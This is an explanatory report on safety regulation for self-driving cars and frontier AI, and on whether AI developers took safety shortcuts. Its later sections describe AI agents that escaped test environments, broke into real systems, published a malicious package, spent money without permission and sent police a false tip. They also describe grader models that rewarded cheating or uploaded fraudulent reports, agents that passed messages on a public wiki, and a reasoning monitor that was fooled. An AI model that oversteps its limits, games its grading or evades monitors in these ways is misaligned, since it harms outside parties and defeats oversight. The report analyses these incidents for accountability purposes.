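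American car makers already certify their own cars, and submitting safety cases to NHTSA would achieve little if the agency lacked the staff to read them. But NHTSA can't test a safety argument the way it can test a finished car, so reading the safety case matters more.

The law also makes a safety case hard to require, because federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 an appeals court sent back part of an airbag rule because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The court wanted tests that give the same result when repeated and that rely on instrument readings rather than opinion. A safety case is an argument, and whether it is convincing is a matter of opinion. The bill tries to avoid this problem by letting NHTSA set "objective content requirements". An inspector could then confirm that a safety case contains a hazard analysis but could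 not fail it for being a poor one, so a safety case as flawed as the Nimrod's could pass.

The bill would stop states from blocking the sale of a system that has a safety case and from requiring their own crash reports, though it preserves some state authority. That could be a serious loss, since California, not NHTSA, took Cruise's cars off the road. The bill would also create a national crash database and make companies report their mileage every quarter. Outsiders could use those figures to calculate crash rates, but the mileage reports would end after five years. People injured by a self-driving car could still sue.

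An industry group that represents Waymo and car makers lobbied for the bill, though unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called some of the vehicle bills then before Congress "anti-consumer gifts to industry".

A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, but still expected the parties to reach an agreement. In June, that vote was still the latest action listed on Bill Sponsor.

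The full committee has passed a related bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which Consumer Reports expected to become part of a large highway bill. A separate part of the highway legislation would set federal rules for driverless trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In July the highway bill's sponsors expected no House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

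### Rules on how the cars drive

NHTSA is also working on its own driving rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would ask for public comment on which "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car needs and how to test them. The agency aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to Claims Journal, Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements.

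A driving test meets the legal requirement for objectivity much better than a safety case does. NHTSA could park a school bus on a track, put out its stop sign and see whether a self-driving car stops. But developers can tune their software to pass a known test, and a test with traffic cones might not have caught Waymo's problem with closed ramps. Driving tests and safety cases would work better together than alone, with the safety case covering situations that no standard test includes.

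The old hardware standards apply until new rules take effect. Bode, a critic of Tesla who writes for Techdirt, reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether the company's Cybercab taxis in Austin violate them. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had gone through the exemption process, but by Bode's account Tesla had not. NHTSA can enforce these standards fairly easily, since anyone can see whether a car has a brake pedal, but they don't measure how well the car drives.

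### Britain, the United Nations and China

Other governments have chosen to check self-driving systems before sale.

| | Who checks before sale | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (SELF DRIVE Act) | The manufacturer | A safety case, shown to NHTSA on request | Bill |
| Britain | The government | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
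| United Nations | National approval authorities, in countries that use type approval | An audited safety case and safety management system, plus track and road tests | Working party agreed a draft in January 2026; full vote planned for that June |
| China | The industry ministry | Mandatory national standards | Drafts published in 2025 and 2026; start planned for 2027 |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, rather than the person in the car, responsible for how the car drives itself. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving it false information, can be a crime, with up to 14 years in prison if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A British prosecutor could have sought much harsher penalties for conduct like Cruise's than the fines Cruise paid in America. Britain's safety benchmark is also stricter than the one in Waymo's study,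 because it is based on careful drivers, who crash less than average ones.

The UN draft would replace a patchwork of rules. An earlier UN regulation, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver stands ready to take over. The draft covers automated driving in general and would require manufacturers to keep reporting on safety after sale. The United States does not approve cars under UN rules, so it could vote for a parallel version without having to adopt it.

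China is moving from voluntary standards to mandatory ones. In March 2025, three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed, and regulators then tightened control of such systems. They published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance that September and one for automated driving in early 2026. Meanwhile, they are approving models individually, starting in December 2025 with two that can drive themselves in limited conditions.

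None of these schemes has run long enough to show whether checks before sale reduce crashes. The checks also take time, and at least three years will pass between Britain's Act and its first full authorisations. If robotaxis prevent as many injuries as Waymo's figures suggest, people in Britain will suffer injuries during that wait that robotaxis would have prevented. But the wait may save lives if a developer like Uber's self-driving division in 2018 applies.

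## Which safety requirements do developers of frontier AI face today?

Frontier AI developers have more legal duties than they did two years ago, but few of those duties set a level of safety that a model must reach. California and the European Union make the largest developers write a safety policy and follow it. China sets pass marks that a chatbot must reach before the public can use it, though these mostly concern the content of its answers. In Washington, six companies have signed a pledge that carries no legal penalty for breaking it.

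These regimes limit engineers to very different degrees. A developer that must meet an outside standard has to change its product until it passes. If the developer only has to follow its own safety policy, it can choose one it already meets. If it only has to disclose information, it can leave the engineering as it is, although readers may judge it badly.

| Regime | Main duty | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks | What failure costs |
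|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI for the public | Meet an outside standard | A government standards committee | The internet regulator, before launch | No launch, or suspension |
| EU: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Meet legal requirements, with standards to supply the detail | Standards bodies, once they finish | Mostly the developer, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal |
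| EU: the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report to the regulator | The developer, but the regulator can object | The Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal |
| California: SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety policy; disclose | The developer | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety policy; disclose | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
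| White House accord | Set up controls and audits | The developer | An auditor it hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |

### Which models the laws cover

American and European lawmakers identify the most capable models by the amount of arithmetic that went into training them. A developer can estimate this before anyone knows what the model can do:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

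6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶, so a model between the two would be covered in the EU but not by SB 53, unless later rounds of training raised its total above 10²⁶. SB 53's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

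Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The European Commission can therefore designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the EU AI Act's threshold.

### California and New York enforce the developer's own promises

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

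Each large developer must publish and follow a policy that explains how it tests for such dangers, what protections it applies and how it guards the model against theft. The policy must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, but the developer doesn't have to adopt any.

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their safety promises, but not for making weak ones. Suppose two companies test whether their models can help make a virus deadlier. Company A promises extra safeguards for any model that answers more than three of ten test questions correctly, while Company B sets its limit at nine. Both then train a model that answers six. Company A breaks the law if it releases its model without the safeguards, but Company B can legally release an equally dangerous model without them. This gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to recommend vague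 wording.

A company may also weaken its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication at least gives researchers the dated record they need to test for drift.

SB 53's disclosure duties are more specific. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

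The fines are small relative to the revenue of large AI developers. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue gains $50 million by skipping tests it had promised and releasing a month early. If the state catches one in four such breaches, the fine has to exceed $200 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the EU's cap of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of $600 million. Bad publicity may deter the company more than California's fine does, but only if customers or investors care about the breach.

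New York's RAISE Act nearly went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have set a required, though vague, level of safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and lawmakers agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety policy and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

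In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has two sets of duties for companies that make general-purpose models. All of them must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Small open-source developers get some exemptions. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also:

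- evaluate the model, which includes having testers attack it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model against theft and tampering

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

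The Act doesn't define how much systemic risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, describes a way for developers to decide. The code covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, a developer that signs the code must define levels of capability, state in advance which level of risk it would accept, and explain why. It then tests the model and may go ahead only if the results meet those criteria. The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, generally by the time of release.

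Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

As in California, the developer therefore proposes the safety level, but in Europe the AI Office can reject it. If Company B told the AI Office that its model was acceptable at eight dangerous answers out of ten, officials would have grounds under the Act to reply that the company had not reduced the risk enough. It is uncertain whether they would do so, because they have had the power to fine for only four months and there are few precedents.

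A harmonised standard could settle much of this argument in advance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Commission's target for an average standard is four years, so even if it made a request in December 2026, developers would wait until the end of 2030.

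### High-risk systems and the missing standards

A separate part of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, whichever model they rely on. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery as examples of high-risk uses. A frontier developer that only supplies the model has the duties for general-purpose models. If it also sells a tool for sorting job applications, it must also meet the high-risk requirements for that tool.

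The Act bans nine other practices. The latest ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, took effect in December 2026. It is closer to a fixed limit on what a product may do than the duties on general-purpose models are, because the developer of an image generator can't comply merely by documenting the problem.

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk uses. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep logs, let a human oversee the rankings, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify a minimum accuracy figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail for these requirements.

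If harmonised standards covered all of these requirements, the company could follow them and get the usual presumption of conformity. Until then, it has to devise its own tests and hope the authorities accept them. Most makers of high-risk systems outside regulated products can assess their own conformity with or without such standards. Makers of remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they must go to a notified body.

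The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed it again. Lawmakers then postponed the rules themselves, partly because the standards weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
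| Listed uses, such as hiring and exams | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

By October 2026, the two bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It is a process standard, much like the one for medical device makers, so it doesn't specify how accurate a system for ranking job applicants has to be. The other standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament.

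The Act generally doesn't apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start, unless the maker later changes its design significantly. The 16-month delay therefore lets more systems for ranking job applicants avoid the requirements altogether, though public authorities that use such systems have a final deadline to comply. But starting on time would have meant enforcing words like "appropriate" against companies that had no agreed way to meet them.

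The Commission's October 2026 plan to speed up standard-setting still needs approval, so it will probably come too late to help much with the AI standards, which were requested in May 2023. Standards now take six years on average, and at that pace the AI standards would be finished in May 2029, after the last high-risk rules begin. If they took the planned four years, they would be finished in May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk rules begin.

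There is also a dispute about who can see the standards committees' work. On 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has to go through the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations. Her recommendations aren't legally binding. Transparency matters because a committee that decides what counts as adequate human oversight in practice decides much of what the law requires. More openness would make industry influence easier to detect, though extra consultation could slow down committees that are already late.

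### China's pass marks

China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. The main mandatory standard for generative AI, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers labelling. A company whose service makes realistic text, images, sound or video must mark the output noticeably and record its origin in the file's metadata. Inspectors can easily check compliance. The label helps people recognise a fake but doesn't make the model less dangerous.

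A recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has more effect on how developers build models. It covers the security of generative AI services, including their training data and answers. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must file them with the internet regulator before launch, and officials use the standard to assess the filings. The standard is formally optional but hard to avoid, much as DO-178C is for aircraft software.

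The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that set numerical pass marks. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and must test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

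These are true performance standards, but most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A 90% pass mark may be adequate for offensive answers, but it would be far too low for biological weapons, because a model that gave usable instructions in one attempt out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

China's government has also published an AI safety framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. Chinese developers therefore face stricter checks before release on the subjects that matter most to the state's control of information than on catastrophic risk.

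### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law that sets safety requirements for frontier models. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) joined President Trump in signing a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

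1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies also undertook to keep their models from hacking into other systems, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of that kind.

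*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text allows for later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

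The accord originally set no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

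The auditor is due a month before the standards it will presumably use. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, so each company can write its own, and an auditor can report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is weak.

How much an audit reveals depends on what the company lets the auditor see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. The lowest relies heavily on information from the company and is roughly the best the industry was achieving in January 2026. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more confidential information and examine the whole company as well as its models. Only at the highest level could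 an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to reach that level in practice.

Brundage and colleagues add that standards for working with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They want rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can discipline bad auditors. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so a single audit without repeated checks would achieve little.

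Nobody can fine a company or block its model solely for breaking the accord, but the accord may still have some effect. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it will struggle to explain that to customers and investors. A court could also treat the promised controls as evidence of what a careful developer does, as American courts do with other voluntary standards.

### Three bills before Congress

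Federal politicians have moved quickly from proposing to override state AI laws to proposing stricter rules of their own. In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would have set uniform national rules on risk policies, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

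Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced a competing bill, the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors had announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

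*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | What a model must satisfy | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company |
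| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a binding safety standard. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. This would close a gap in rules that apply only at the point of sale, since a model can do harm inside the company that built it. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

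The MONITOR Act would create a licence similar to an aircraft's type certificate. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That suggests developers face more informal pressure before a release than the accord's text implies. A formal licence would at least give them a published procedure, and a later administration would find it harder to drop.

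Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of development. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them. It could also require a set amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. If Gan's model is right that a common limit on research computing cuts the risk far more than compulsory safety work, these powers could matter more than the testing.

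The SAFE AI Act's drawback is that most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, most measures would not begin until July 2028. A shorter wait would give CAISI less time to write safety standards for a technology whose risks nobody yet measures well.

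None of the three is close to passing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Sponsors of any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will have to reintroduce it.

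## Have frontier AI developers taken safety shortcuts?

The public record contains one probable safety shortcut by a frontier AI developer, several honest errors, and some disputes that outsiders can't settle. The record is thin because the companies hold most of the evidence. There is no shared standard to judge them by, so critics rely on the companies' own promises and ordinary engineering practice.

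A broken promise is fairly easy to demonstrate, but it shows only that a company did less than it said it would. If two companies run identical tests, the one that promised more will look worse. Companies can also be judged against ordinary engineering practice, which covers precautions that any careful engineer would take, such as checking that a sealed test environment is sealed. A company can fall short of this standard without having promised anything, but the standard gives little guidance on unsolved problems, such as how to tell whether a model will behave the same way outside a test as it did inside one.

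Neither comparison reveals why a company left something out, because the evidence of its motive is usually in internal messages.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, reporting what the models can and can't do, and protecting the model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

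Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
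|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports are too low for that.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. Some high scores mean little too. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they didn't generate any.

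All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where members seem to have followed the advice that best served their own interests. But the scores aren't enough to tell whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The commitments also included no way of checking compliance, which the 2026 White House accord is meant to address with outside auditors.

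### Less time to test

The strongest reported case of a shortcut comes from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough under pressure to release models quickly. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

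OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automated tests can run 10,000 prepared questions on a model overnight, but they are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has written a question about, and those dangers might take two months to discover.

If the eight people were right about the reason, this was a shortcut. But they spoke anonymously, and no outsider has compared what the shorter and longer tests would have found. OpenAI also said, correctly, that there was no agreed recipe for some of these tests. No standard then in force set a minimum testing time. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published a few months later, agree to give evaluators adequate time.

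### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and improving the rest, while Semafor describes the new approach as more flexible.

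Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quotes this passage from the policy, along with a remark by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Gan's model of an AI race supports part of this argument, since in the model a limit loses most of its benefit if only one lab adopts it. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage.

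Under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, a policy loosened because of rivals looks more like drift than learning. However, drift normally goes unnoticed, whereas Anthropic announced and explained the change. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), also provides for regular risk reports and their review by outside experts.

The change is hard to call a shortcut because the profession has never agreed that a developer should pause at any particular point. California's SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes the new policy and its reasons. By 8 July, Anthropic had already reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so anyone checking whether it kept its promises must first find out which version applied at the time.

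### One sentence, two readings

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 without the safeguards required by the company's safety policy. The dispute is about the wording of that policy, the Preparedness Framework, which requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said the release therefore broke SB 53, which obliges developers to follow their own policies.

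OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model, according to Fortune (2026).

If OpenAI's reading is right, it didn't break a promise. But it published the clarification alongside the model, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI intended this reading from the start or adopted it as an excuse. Drafts of the framework from before the release might show which, if OpenAI disclosed them.

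OpenAI's caution had also exposed it to the charge. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that OpenAI treated the model as high-risk without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. A company that waited for proof would have triggered no safeguards and faced no complaint. No outside standard could have resolved the dispute, because SB 53 enforces whatever the company wrote, even where it is ambiguous.

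### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials to get information for their task, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had isolated the environment, but the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

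Critics argued that a model able to do this had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company must have safeguards in place before it continues development. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked OpenAI through Fortune (2026) whether the model had reached that level. Calvin relied on his reading of the published framework, not on OpenAI's test results, so this is another dispute about the company's wording.

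The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

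In one incident, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

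Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented these incidents or made them less likely. Engineers could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs live, or told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. None of these precautions requires new science. Since 2008, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has recommended that people who test computer security by attacking it first agree in writing on which systems they may attack.

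No public evidence shows that anyone skipped these checks to save time, so honest error is the fairer description. But Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test that Irregular had also built. From January to July, nobody at either company checked the connection closely enough to notice that it was open.

### What the tests had missed

Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on the test environment. In July, it said the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, as the models had written in their reasoning. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured continuing the task, and were willing to risk harm to finish it.

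The new view rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record of the PyPI case and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models always stated correctly, before acting, that they were in a simulation.

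Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated a problem this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. No standard could have required that test, because nobody had thought of it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would also have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic says a separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably catches such behaviour.

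This part of the failure comes from immature science, but Anthropic could have prevented the harm without solving the scientific problem. A sealed test environment would have contained Mythos 5's recklessness whatever its cause, much as the Therac-20's interlocks kept its typing bug from harming patients.

OpenAI's further disclosures include failures of both kinds. By mid-October the company had disclosed 19 incidents. In one, a model found a way around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers correct. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a good grade. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thinks that before the Hugging Face incident, graders may have rewarded cheating in this way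 because they failed to notice it. In October another OpenAI grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own.

### Months before anyone noticed

Some incidents went undiscovered for weeks or months.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Company found it | Company told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
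| OpenAI model spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

In the last case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming it might have seen someone matching a description. The police software marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

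Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to fill in forms. A hazard analysis would probably have caught this omission, because filling in a form is one of the more obvious things an agent can do on a web page.

Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days, and the call to the police came nine days later. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only those nine days, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a stricter deadline. SB 53 allows 15 days, and it wouldn't have covered the tip anyway, because its definition of a critical safety incident is mostly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

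Monitoring at this scale is hard. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. However, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system for blocking escape attempts in real time that Anthropic had in place by 31 August, about a month after it disclosed the break-ins. A precaution a company can add within weeks was probably feasible earlier, so the lack of live monitoring may have been a shortcut, even though the open connection was an accident. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

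Outsiders were sometimes the first to find out that AI agents had gone rogue. In September, OpenAI adopted a policy on disclosing such incidents, after researchers and journalists had reported that its agents were using a German wiki page as a message board. The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep an incident secret. The company also notes that there is no industry-wide standard for these disclosures (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

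Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches 481 million records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

### Disputes with safety staff

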